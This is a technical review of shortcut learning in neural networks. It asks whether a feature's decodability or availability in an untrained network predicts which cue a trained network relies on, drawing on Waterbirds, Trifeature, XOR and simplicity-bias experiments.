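# Feature availability and decodability as predictors of which shortcut a neural network adopts

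## What is a shortcut, and how can we tell which feature a network uses?

Shortcut learning is a common failure in which a neural network gets the right answers on familiar data by using a cue that has little to do with the task, and then fails when the cue is missing or misleading. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which grouped together failures that researchers had described separately. These included a pneumonia detector that picked up hospital-specific marks on X-rays and a language model that judged arguments by the presence of the word "not". Training data usually contain several cues that could produce the right answers, so researchers have tried to find out what determines which one a network uses, and whether they can predict it before training starts.

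### A bird classifier that relies on the background

A standard example is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by combining photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water. The network's task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or pelican, or a landbird. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on these images. It correctly classified every training image and 97.3% of new images with the same proportions, but only 60.0% of new images from the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, where random guessing would score 50%.

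A feature is any property of the input that a network could use to predict the label, such as the kind of bird or the background here. The kind of bird is the core feature because it defines the task and still predicts the label when the pictures change. The background is a shortcut feature because it predicts the label in the training images, but relying on it causes errors elsewhere. People make this distinction based on their purposes, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that a network cannot infer it from the training data. In synthetic studies, where neither feature is the "real" task, researchers usually call the more reliable one core.

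Some definitions are stricter. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) requires a spurious feature, its term for a shortcut, to carry information about the target during training that the core feature lacks. The Waterbirds background would not qualify, because the species alone determines the label. Most of the literature uses the wider definition, which also covers the more puzzling cases in which a network relies on a cue it did not need.

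In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two properties that might lead a network to use a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature alone gives the right label in the training data. In Waterbirds, it is 95% for the background and 100% for the bird. Availability is how easily a network can extract and use the feature, regardless of how well it predicts the label. An experiment in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a rough idea of availability in Waterbirds. One ResNet-50 learned to identify the bird type and another the background. Both reached 100% accuracy on their training images, but on new images the background network scored 96% and the bird network 88%. The background therefore seems to be more available than the bird, although it is less predictive.

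### What training changes, and how architectures differ

A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The resulting numbers, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. The last layer turns the activations it receives into a score for each label.

Stochastic gradient descent trains a network on small random batches of examples. For each batch, it computes a loss, a number that grows with the network's errors, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it. The usual loss is an average over the training set and has no term for which feature should produce the right answer. On Waterbirds, a rule based only on the background greatly reduces this average because it is right for 95% of the training images. Gradient descent also tends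 to learn simple functions even when more complex ones would fit as well or better, a tendency called simplicity bias.

A network's architecture specifies which numbers enter which sums. In a fully connected network, every unit receives every activation from the previous layer, so each pixel of an image has its own weights. A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50, slides small filters across the image and applies the same weights at every position. A recurrent network processes a sequence, such as a sentence, one element at a time and carries forward a running summary called its hidden state. A transformer splits the input into tokens, which may be pieces of text or square patches of an image. Its attention layers mix information between tokens in proportions that depend on the input.

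Such differences can determine which shortcuts a network is able to use. Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer fully connected network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) each separated the two classes. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects appeared elsewhere.

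The network may have used location because it separates the two classes by a wider margin than counting white pixels does. If each pixel in the two "star" corners has a weight of +1 and each pixel in the other two has a weight of −1, a star of *s* white pixels sums to +*s* and a moon of *m* white pixels sums to −*m*, a gap of *s* + *m*. Counting white pixels also takes a single sum, but its gap is only *s* − *m*. Geirhos and colleagues add in a footnote that a convolutional network could not use the location shortcut because of its design. Strictly, this is true of a network that averages its filter responses over all positions before it classifies; fully connected layers on top would preserve some information about location.

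### Conflict items, randomisation and probes

We cannot tell which feature a network uses from its accuracy on ordinary test data, because the features there point to the same label. Suppose a network learns from red triangles, labelled A, and blue squares, labelled B. Colour and shape each have a predictivity of 100%. The experimenter then tests the network on blue triangles and red squares, which are called conflict items because their colour and shape point to different labels.

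| Rule the network has learned | Red triangle (training) | Blue square (training) | Blue triangle (conflict) | Red square (conflict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A if red | A | B | B | A |
| A if triangle | A | B | A | B |
| A if red or triangle | A | B | A | A |
| A only if red and triangle | A | B | B | B |

All four rules fit the training data perfectly, and only the conflict items distinguish them. If experimenters report only the overall share of conflict items on which the network follows colour, they cannot tell the last two rules apart, because both follow colour on exactly half of those items. A network that guesses also follows colour on half of them on average. Experimenters can distinguish the two rules by reporting separate figures for blue triangles and red squares.

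With photographs, reliance on a feature is usually a matter of degree. The Waterbirds network scored 60.0% on its worst group, which suggests that it used both features to some extent, since it would have scored close to 0% if it had used only the background. To measure reliance, Hermann and colleagues give a trained network 900 inputs that evenly cover the combinations of two features, including conflicting ones, and measure how closely its decisions follow each feature. The difference between these two measurements is a reliance score that runs from −1 (core feature only) to +1 (shortcut only). They then subtract the score of a statistically optimal classifier, because when the two features are imperfect and correlated, even the best possible rule may rely partly on the shortcut.

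Randomisation breaks the link between one feature and the label while leaving everything else unchanged. If every triangle and square in the test set gets a random colour, a network that uses colour falls to 50% accuracy and one that uses shape stays at 100%. The method also works when the altered feature doesn't point to an obvious label. Tanaka and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a given problem. Both algorithms use only the order of a problem's numerical values, so randomly stretching those values changed neither the algorithms' behaviour nor the correct predictions. The model's R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. This means that much of its success had depended on information that didn't affect which algorithm did better.

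We can also test whether a network uses a feature by deleting it, but the network may treat the blank left behind as evidence for a particular class. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) blacked out the half of an image that had held a handwritten 0 or 1. They noted that the network might still base its answer on the empty half, which resembles a 1 more than a 0 because a 1 has fewer white pixels.

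Probes examine a network's activations instead of its answers. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a feature from one layer's activations while the network's weights stay fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because a probe takes measurements without affecting the network. For a vector of activations *h*, the probe computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where softmax turns scores into probabilities and the probe learns only the weights *W* and offsets *b*. The probe's accuracy on new inputs measures the feature's decodability.

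The probe is deliberately linear, because a powerful enough classifier could recover almost anything the input contains from the activations, or even from the raw pixels. A linear probe succeeds only where the feature is already in a convenient form. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, caution that linear readout is still only a proxy for what a network can use, since most of the network's own layers are nonlinear. A related measure, extractability, grades how easy a feature is to read by how few bits a probe needs to encode the feature's labels.

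Probe accuracy needs a baseline. With two equally common classes, chance is 50%, so a probe with 55% accuracy is barely better than guessing. But chance may be too low a baseline. Alain and Bengio probed a network for classifying handwritten digits before training it and found that its random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Comparing a trained network with the same network before training therefore shows how much training added to decodability.

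The probe can also inflate measured decodability. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in a vocabulary a random label, which a probe could predict only by memorising it. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A larger, nonlinear probe reached 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels. Because the larger probe can memorise more, its score on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about what the network encodes.

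### Why a decodable feature need not be a used one

A probe that beats every baseline shows that a feature is present in the activations, but not that the network's answers depend on it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes on the trained networks still distinguished past from present with 78% to 83% accuracy, against a chance level of 50%, and did about as well as on networks trained with both tenses. Much of the tense information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy dropped to between 60% and 63%.

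The same gap appears with the core feature in Waterbirds. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) took a conventionally trained network that scored 68.8% on its worst group and retrained only its last layer, using images in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds. The score rose to 91.1%, so the earlier layers had already encoded the bird well enough, and the original last layer had given the background too much weight. The network had been pretrained on other photographs, which may account for part of its knowledge of birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also found the gap without pretraining, in networks trained on images that paired an easy digit with a harder picture. When the two agreed in every training image, the networks scored 0% on the worst group of images in which they conflicted, yet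 in two of the three versions of the dataset a linear classifier could read the harder feature from the activations with high accuracy.

A network can also use a feature that is hard to decode. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count objects, then copied activations from one image's forward pass into another's and checked whether the network's answer changed. In the final layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the patches that contained objects, but copying those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the count was hard to read from the same patches, yet copying their activations changed the answer. The evidence comes from one network and very simple images, but it is enough to show that we can't safely infer whether a network uses a feature from how easily the feature can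 be decoded.

Recent work on language models also finds that a probe can depend on features that have little effect on the model's output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) tested this in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. Removing the internal features that only the probe depended on changed none of the model's top predictions, while removing those that only the output depended on changed all of them. The experimenters chose the two sets not to overlap, so these results don't show how often probe and output diverge in practice. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) also concludes that many of the features with weight in a probe have little effect on the model's behaviour.

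### What would count as an answer

Researchers need conflict items or randomisation to establish which feature a trained network uses. A probe can still be useful earlier, as a forecast. When two features both predict the label in the training data, what can researchers measure before training to predict which one the network will use, and does the answer depend on the architecture?

Researchers need to establish a feature's availability before training the network, because availability is easy to define circularly. Hermann and colleagues introduce it as whatever makes a network more likely to use a feature than the statistics alone would warrant. If an experimenter inferred availability from the trained network's behaviour, it would explain nothing to say that the network used the background because it was more available. Researchers avoid this by setting availability themselves when they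 build the data, for instance by making one object larger than the other. Alternatively, they probe the network while its weights are still random.

If predictivity alone determined which feature a network uses, the network would always use the more predictive one, and it would use each of two equally predictive features in about half of training runs started from different random weights. If availability also matters, then in nearly every run the network should use whichever of two equally predictive features scored higher on availability beforehand. A large enough advantage in availability should make the network use the less predictive feature.

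An experimenter can isolate the architecture's effect by training different networks on the same data. If the data alone determined which feature a network uses, fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks would classify the same conflict items the same way. Opposite classifications that persist across random starting weights would be evidence against this. The stars and moons example already provides such evidence, though it is an extreme case because one design cannot use one of the features at all.

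Different architectures might also adopt different shortcuts even if each uses the feature that a probe decodes best from its own untrained layers. The same rule would then predict the shortcut in every network, but the shortcut would vary with the architecture because how easy a feature is to use would depend on both the feature and the network. Geirhos and colleagues list the loss function and the optimisation procedure as further sources of such preferences, so a fair comparison has to hold both constant across the networks.

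## Does an untrained network already show which feature will be used?

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, probed image networks before training them, then checked which of two equally predictive features each trained network represented better. In every pair they tried, the trained network better represented the feature that had been easier to decode from the untrained network. In a separate experiment with strings of bits, a network relied on an easy feature even though a harder one predicted the correct label more often.

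### What random weights preserve

Hermann and Lampinen's main dataset, Trifeature, consists of computer-drawn objects, each with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They drew each of the 1,000 combinations 100 times, rotating the object by up to 45 degrees and placing it at random in a larger image. The shapes include triangles and circles. *What to align in multimodal contrastive learning?* (2024), which reused the images, gives stripes and grids as examples of the textures. A second dataset uses Navon figures, in which a large letter is made of small copies of a different letter. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture.

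Hermann and Lampinen trained linear probes on the upper layers of two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. AlexNet is an older design that ends in several fully connected layers. ResNet-50 is much deeper and averages its filter responses over all positions just before the final layer. The probes were trained on images in which the features varied independently, because otherwise a probe for shape could have scored well by detecting colour.

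In untrained AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was the easiest Trifeature property to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Probes decoded colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. On the Navon images, probe accuracy for both the large and the small letters was over 60% from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and about 25% from ResNet-50 just before its averaging step. With 23 possible letters, chance was 4.3%. Accuracy fell in AlexNet's fully connected layers, but the order of the Trifeature properties stayed the same.

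Random weights can preserve a feature because a randomly weighted sum still gives different results for different inputs. Suppose a filter has weights of 0.7 for red, −0.2 for green and 0.4 for blue. A pure red patch produces 0.7 and a pure blue patch produces 0.4. A dim red patch could also produce 0.4, so this filter alone can't always tell red from blue. But a layer has many filters with different random weights, and together they give each colour its own pattern of outputs. The probe only has to learn which pattern goes with which colour.

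This probably also explains why colour came first. A red object produces much the same average filter responses whatever its position or orientation. Its shape depends on how pixels far apart relate to each other, and rotating or moving the object changes which pixels those are. The activations still contain the shape information, but it is harder to extract with a single weighted sum.

### Enhancement and suppression during training

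Hermann and Lampinen next trained networks to classify one feature while the other two varied independently of the label. They call a feature enhanced if it is easier to decode after training than before, and suppressed if it is harder. Training enhanced the feature that defined the task, unless probes could already decode it perfectly. It suppressed the other two, though they remained decodable above chance.

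They then trained the networks on images in which two features were perfectly correlated. Every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, for example, so a network could classify the images by shape, colour or both. After this training, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet and shape considerably less so. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was more decodable. ResNet-50 gave the same results, and in both networks the feature that was more decodable after training had also been more decodable before it.

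The losing feature sometimes became harder to decode than in the random network, although it predicted every label. In AlexNet, this happened to shape in the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer when colour was the alternative, and to texture in the last convolutional layer when shape was the alternative. A network can therefore perform well on the training data without keeping, let alone strengthening, every feature that would have helped.

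Another experiment used imperfect pairings, in which one feature always determined the label and a second feature matched it with a probability between 0.1 (chance, with ten values) and 0.9. If shape and colour matched with probability 0.5, for example, half the triangles were red and the rest were other colours. Training suppressed the second feature by roughly the same amount across most of this range, and the feature became slightly more decodable than before training only at 0.9. Training therefore affected a feature that agreed with the label most of the time much as it affected an irrelevant one, at least when another feature predicted the label perfectly. Hermann and Lampinen had expected the second feature to become more decodable as the match improved.

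### An easy feature against a more reliable one

None of these image experiments paired two imperfect features that differed in reliability. Hermann and Lampinen tested that case with strings of 32 bits. The first 16 bits carried an easy feature, which a single weighted sum can extract. The other 16 carried a hard feature, the exclusive or (XOR) of their first two bits, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

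| First bit | Second bit | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who knows only one of the bits can do no better than guess their XOR. Of the two rows where the first bit is 0, one has an XOR of 0 and the other has an XOR of 1, and the same is true of the two rows where the first bit is 1. The table is symmetrical, so this also holds for the second bit.

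A weighted sum of both bits fails too. Suppose the rule is to answer 1 whenever *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c* is above zero, where *a* and *b* are the bits. The first row requires *c* ≤ 0. The two middle rows require *w*₂ + *c* > 0 and *w*₁ + *c* > 0, and adding these gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c* > 0. Since *c* is not positive, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *c* must be above zero, so the rule answers 1 in the last row, where the right answer is 0. A network therefore needs a hidden layer to compute XOR. One hidden unit can detect that at least one bit is 1 and another that both are, and subtracting the second output from the first gives XOR.

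Hermann and Lampinen created each example by choosing a label and then drawing random bits for each half of the input so that its feature matched the label with a set probability. They fixed the predictivity of XOR at 0.9 and varied the easy feature's from 0.5, where it is useless, to 1. They trained a five-layer fully connected network on 256 examples and measured its reliance on each feature by randomising the other.

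When the easy feature had low predictivity, the network relied on XOR, which shows that 256 examples were enough to learn XOR. As the easy feature's predictivity rose, the network shifted towards it. At a predictivity of 0.8, the network already relied more on the easy feature, although XOR was still right more often.

The best possible rule given both features would instead follow XOR whenever they disagree. With these settings they disagree on 26% of examples, made up of 18% where XOR is right and 8% where the easy feature is right. Following XOR would therefore classify 90% of all examples correctly, compared with 80% for using only the easy feature.

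The preference again matched what probes could decode before training. In runs with the easy feature at 0.65, probes could decode that feature from the untrained network with about 75% accuracy (chance was 50%), but could not decode XOR above chance. The network learned the easy feature first. Its reliance on that feature peaked early and then declined as it learned XOR, though some remained at the end of training.

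Probes on the trained networks could decode XOR reliably only when the network was using it. Nonlinear probes trained on more examples did little better. Yet a probe could decode a single input bit from either half with around 80% accuracy, even when that half's feature did not predict the label. The networks had kept much of the information needed for XOR without computing it.

### Are easy features represented more consistently?

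Hermann and Lampinen also compared trained networks with one another. For each network, they measured how different its activations were for every pair of images, then correlated these measurements between two networks. A correlation of 1 would mean that pairs of images with more similar activations in one network also had more similar activations in the other.

Pairs of networks trained to classify shape had an average similarity of 0.624, compared with 0.408 for pairs trained to classify texture, the harder feature. Even pairs of untrained networks had a similarity of 0.619. In the bit-string experiment, networks that used the easy feature also resembled each other more than networks that had to use XOR.

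One reason may be that a network can compute XOR in several ways. The two hidden units described above give the same outputs for 01 and 10 but different outputs for 00 and 11. Another solution uses one unit that responds to 01 and one that responds to 10, so it gives different outputs for those two inputs but the same outputs for 00 and 11. Hermann and Lampinen point out that the similarity tables of these two solutions are negatively correlated, although both solutions are correct. More generally, *Representation biases* (2025) notes that the natural ways of representing a linear feature are equivalent up to a linear transformation, whereas a nonlinear feature can have several natural representations that are not equivalent in this way.

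The feature a network had learned to classify affected its similarity to other networks much more than its architecture (AlexNet or ResNet-50) did. Networks trained on different features were less similar to each other than to untrained networks. These results don't show that architecture has little effect on the choice of shortcut, because the comparison was limited in two ways. Both architectures are convolutional, and the label depended on only one feature, so there was no choice between features.

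### How good is the evidence for prediction?

Hermann and Lampinen suggest that analysing an untrained network could predict, with little compute, which features a model might use. Their evidence is thin because they tested only two pairs of visual features, colour with shape and shape with texture, and one pair of binary features. If initial decodability were unrelated to which feature the model used, all three predictions would still be right one time in eight. AlexNet and ResNet-50 gave matching results on the visual pairs, which makes those results more trustworthy but does not test any new features.

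The visual experiments also measured the outcome with probes instead of conflict items, so they do not show whether colour or shape determined the networks' answers. Only the bit-string experiment measured reliance directly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives another reason not to infer reliance from decodability. It found that networks trained to report several features represented some more strongly than others in their activations, even after learning all of them.

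Colour also differs from shape in many ways besides its decodability. Some other property of colour could make it both easy to decode from an untrained network and likely to be used by a trained one. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to vary how easily the same kind of feature can be decoded from the untrained network while keeping its predictivity fixed.

In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) came close to this. They treated an image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, so that adding a faint pattern to the image moves the point in some direction *v*. For a network *f* with random weights, a small move changes the output by about *v*ᵀ∇*f*(*x*), where ∇*f*(*x*) is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. The squared change, averaged over many random initializations, is *v*ᵀ*Gv*, with *G* = E[∇*f*(*x*)∇*f*(*x*)ᵀ].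 Sorting the eigenvectors of *G* by eigenvalue ranks directions by how much they affect the output, without any training or data.

They then planted a shortcut in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In every training image, they replaced the content along chosen directions with a weak signal that identified the class. Whichever directions they chose, the signal had the same strength and predicted every label. When they used the highest-ranked directions, a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, learned little about the objects themselves and scored very low on ordinary test images, which lacked the signal. When they used the lowest-ranked directions, the network generalised well to these images.

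This is stronger evidence than a comparison of colour with shape, because only the direction of the signal changed. However, the ranking measures how strongly a random network's output responds to a feature, which isn't quite the same as decodability, or how well a probe can read the feature from the activations. The planted patterns were also artificial, and the test covered one architecture.

A network may be unable to use a feature if it responds to that feature too weakly before training. Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, placed two classes as concentric circles in one plane of a high-dimensional input and filled the other dimensions with noise. A fully connected network could learn the circles whatever the plane's orientation. A ResNet-18 succeeded only if untrained ResNets responded strongly along both axes of the plane.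 If they responded strongly along only one axis, the trained network fitted the noise and failed on new data.

### Measuring how the network would learn

A probe measures what a random network computes, but the choice between features depends on how training changes the weights. The neural tangent kernel describes these changes. For two inputs it is *K*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*′), where the gradients are now taken with respect to the weights. If *K*(*x*, *x*′) is large and positive, a weight change that raises the output for *x* also raises it for *x*′. A network should therefore learn a labelling quickly when pairs of inputs with the same label have high kernel values and pairs with different labels have low ones. This match between kernel and labels is called alignment.

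Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, tested whether a labelling's alignment with the network's kernel before training predicts how hard it is to learn. They gave the CIFAR-10 images artificial labels with decreasing alignment and trained several networks on each labelling. As alignment decreased, accuracy fell and a ResNet-18 took longer to fit the labels. The kernel ranked the tasks well but predicted the networks' accuracy poorly. Each network had only one labelling to learn, so the experiment shows which features are hard to learn but not which one a network would use when two are available.

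Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, measured alignment on datasets with shortcuts, including Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is correlated with gender. They call a labelling's alignment its availability. Labels that reflected the shortcut had higher availability than the true labels. This comparison did not predict the shortcut in advance, because Lim and colleagues identified the shortcut labels from the trained networks' predictions and tracked the kernel during training. The reported gap in availability between the shortcut and true labels was also small on Waterbirds with the standard loss, at 0.015 after 1,000 updates, with a spread of 0.045 across five runs.

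Their comparison of two starting points is more informative. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats using images in which 95% of the cats but only 5% of the dogs were dark. When the network started from random weights, the colour labels had higher availability and the network depended on colour. When it started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes many dogs and cats, the true labels had higher availability and the network depended more on the animals. The architecture and training images were the same in both cases, so the starting weights caused the difference. But pretraining changes many things about a network at once, so the experiment can't show that the change in availability caused the change in what the network used.

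### Where the forecast fails

Lim and colleagues also report a case where availability predicted the wrong feature. They made the birds in Waterbirds 40% smaller and trained a ResNet-18 from random weights. The background labels had lower availability than the true labels throughout training, yet the network's final predictions were closer to the background labels. About 78% of the training images showed landbirds, and the network first learned to classify every image as a landbird. Those predictions matched the true labels slightly better than the background labels, which raised the true labels' availability. The network adopted the background later, but availability did not reflect this because it depended mostly on what the network learned first.

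*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) argues that shortcut reliance depends on how reliably a cue predicts the label early in training, and that this holds for many classes of model. On that account, two networks with identical starting weights could adopt different features if their early training examples differed. This suggests that the training data can affect which feature is adopted in ways that no measurement of an untrained network would capture. For example, a probe for colour in an untrained network gives the same result whether or not colour predicts the label.

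The training objective can also matter. In *Learning the Unlearned*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on Trifeature without labels. They used contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar activations to two altered versions of the same image and dissimilar activations to different images. After training with a method called SimCLR, probes decoded colour with 100% accuracy, texture with 92% and shape with 44%. With another method, MoCo-v2, the figures were 100%, 99% and 85%. Colour still ranked first, but texture ranked above shape, the reverse of what Hermann and Lampinen had found both before training and after training with labels. Zhang and colleagues did not probe their network before training, so the order may already have been different in an untrained ResNet-18. The alterations used in contrastive learning can also destroy some features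 and spare others. Whatever the cause, Hermann and Lampinen's ranking does not hold for every network and training method that uses the same images.

In other domains, probing an untrained network may recover too much or too little information to be useful. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compared a trained transformer for designing molecules with an untrained copy. Probes on the untrained copy came within 0.036 of the trained network's score on every molecular property. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so the probe scores did not reflect what training had accomplished. When nearly every feature is about as decodable before training as after, decodability is a poor predictor of which one a network will use.

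Language models show the opposite problem. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched individual activation dimensions for 175 features, both in three language models and in copies of them with random weights. None of the features reached the threshold for a readable feature in the random copies of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and only 11 did in the random copy of Mistral 7B. The search was stricter than a linear probe, which can combine all the dimensions. But the result makes sense, because a model has to learn the meaning of a word from text, whereas a pixel's colour is already present in the input. For language models, measuring a feature's availability is more informative after pretraining, before the model learns the specific task.

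## Does a network ignore a reliable feature that is harder to compute?

A network often ignores the harder feature, even when that feature is right more often. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which one feature was simpler to compute than all the others. The networks they trained relied on that feature alone. The paper's definition of simplicity depends only on the data, not on a network's weights, so it predicts the same shortcut for every architecture.

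### Simplicity as a number of cuts

Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. When the feature is a single number, each piece is a cut on the number line.

The simplest feature is the linear block, in which positive examples have values from 0.1 to 1 and negative examples from −1 to −0.1, so one cut at zero separates them. In a *k*-slab block, the two classes occupy *k* alternating intervals, so a classifier needs *k* − 1 cuts. With the default settings, the negative examples of a 3-slab block lie within 0.27 of zero, and the positive examples lie between 0.47 and 1 from zero on either side.

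| Value | Class in the linear block | Class in the 3-slab block |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | negative | positive |
| −0.2 | negative | negative |
| 0.2 | positive | negative |
| 0.8 | positive | positive |

The best single cut on the 3-slab block gets 75% of examples right, because it misclassifies the half of the positive examples on the far side. Separating the classes fully takes two cuts on this block, four on a 5-slab block and six on a 7-slab block. The gap between neighbouring intervals is 0.2 in every block, so the simple feature's classes are no further apart than those of the complex features. The intervals do get narrower as their number grows, from 0.24 in a 5-slab block to 0.11 in a 7-slab block.

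Each example in the main synthetic datasets consists of 50 such numbers, one from each block. One dataset has one linear block and 49 with 5 slabs, and another has one 5-slab block and 49 with 7 slabs. Every block predicts the label perfectly. Shah and colleagues then rotated the data at random, so each number a network receives is a mixture of the original 50.

They also made an image version, MNIST-CIFAR, by placing a handwritten digit from MNIST above a CIFAR-10 photograph. Images in one class always pair a 0 with a car, and images in the other always pair a 1 with a truck. The digit corresponds to the linear block and the photograph to the slabs.

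### Which features the trained networks used

Shah and colleagues randomised one set of features at a time and measured the AUC, a score for how well a network ranks examples of one class above examples of the other. An AUC of 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They tested fully connected networks, convolutional networks and GRUs, a type of recurrent network. On both synthetic datasets, the AUC fell to about 0.5 when they randomised the simplest feature and stayed at 1.0 when they randomised the other 49 together. Randomising those 49 also hardly changed the distribution of the networks' raw scores, so they had little effect on the networks' confidence.

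The networks could have learned the slabs, because when Shah and colleagues removed the simplest feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy with the remaining ones. Even when the data contained 249 slabs, a fully connected network with 2,000 hidden units still used only the linear feature. The result also held with three optimisers, four activation functions, dropout, and initial weights ten times larger or smaller than usual.

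By contrast, in a dataset made only of 5-slabs, networks with different random starting weights relied on different slabs. We would expect this if simplicity determines the choice, since no feature was simpler than another.

The image results were similar. Four convolutional networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.54 when the digits were random, and an AUC of 1.00 when the photographs were random. This held for three pairings of digits and photographs. Yet GoogLeNet told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the photographs alone.

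The networks may still have encoded the photograph without using it, as Kirichenko and colleagues often found with similar pairs. The training method can also change how much of the photograph a network encodes. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks in several rounds, using a method meant to teach them more varied features. Probes decoded the CIFAR content much better from the middle layers of late-round networks than from those of early-round networks.

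Shah and colleagues also compared architectures by looking for universal perturbations, which are small fixed changes that make a network's answers wrong when added to every input. On the dataset with a linear feature, 99.6% of the perturbation fell on that feature. The fully connected, convolutional and GRU networks had essentially the same perturbation, so one computed for any of them should also work on the others. But the experiment gave the architectures little opportunity to differ, because convolutional and recurrent designs are useful when neighbouring inputs are related, and the random rotation had removed any such relationship.

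A network that relies on a single feature is fragile, because changing that one number is enough to change its answer. Shah and colleagues tried to correct this with adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs that have been altered to cause errors, up to a set size limit. They used ten 5-slabs with narrow gaps and ten 7-slabs with wide ones. A network could withstand changes of size 0.30 by combining the 5-slabs, but needed the 7-slabs to withstand anything larger. The trained networks combined several 5-slabs and ignored the 7-slabs. When the size limit exceeded 0.30, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

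### When the simple feature is less reliable

So far every feature in the synthetic data predicted the label perfectly, so a network could use only one of them without losing accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues then made the linear feature less reliable. They set it to a random value between −0.1 and 0.1 in 10% of the examples, regardless of the label. The best cut classifies half of these examples correctly, so the feature's predictivity was 95%. The other 49 features were 7-slabs, each with a predictivity of 100%.

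They trained fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers on 40,000 examples, which was enough to learn the 7-slabs to about 100% accuracy when the linear feature was absent. When the linear feature was present, test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, and randomising that feature reduced accuracy to 50%. These were the best results from 180 combinations of training settings, with up to 10 million updates each. The networks relied entirely on the less reliable linear feature and ignored the more reliable slabs, whereas in the XOR experiment the network still made some use of the harder feature.

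Training accuracy was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%. No rule based on the linear feature can exceed about 95% on new data, so the networks must have memorised many of the examples where that feature was uninformative. A rule based on any one of the 49 slabs would have classified both those examples and new ones correctly.

Earlier learning can weaken a network's preference for the simpler feature, but it didn't remove it in an experiment by Shah and colleagues. They took a network that had already learned to use 7-slabs, blended its weights with random ones, and trained the result on data that also contained a perfectly predictive linear feature. When at least half of the blend was random, the network ended up using only the linear feature. When none of it was random, the network still began to use the linear feature alongside the slabs.

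### Why a linear feature has an advantage

Shah and colleagues proved a version of their result for a network with one hidden layer. The data have one linear feature, equal to the label (+1 or −1), and one 3-slab feature, which is 0 for negative examples and +1 or −1 at random for positive ones. All the other inputs are noise. The theorem assumes small random starting weights, large batches, and a number of examples that grows at least as fast as *d*², where *d* is the number of inputs. Only the first layer is trained. After a fixed number of updates, the network makes almost no errors. Its weights on the slab feature have barely changed from their starting values, and its weights on the linear feature are larger by a factor of at least about √*d*.

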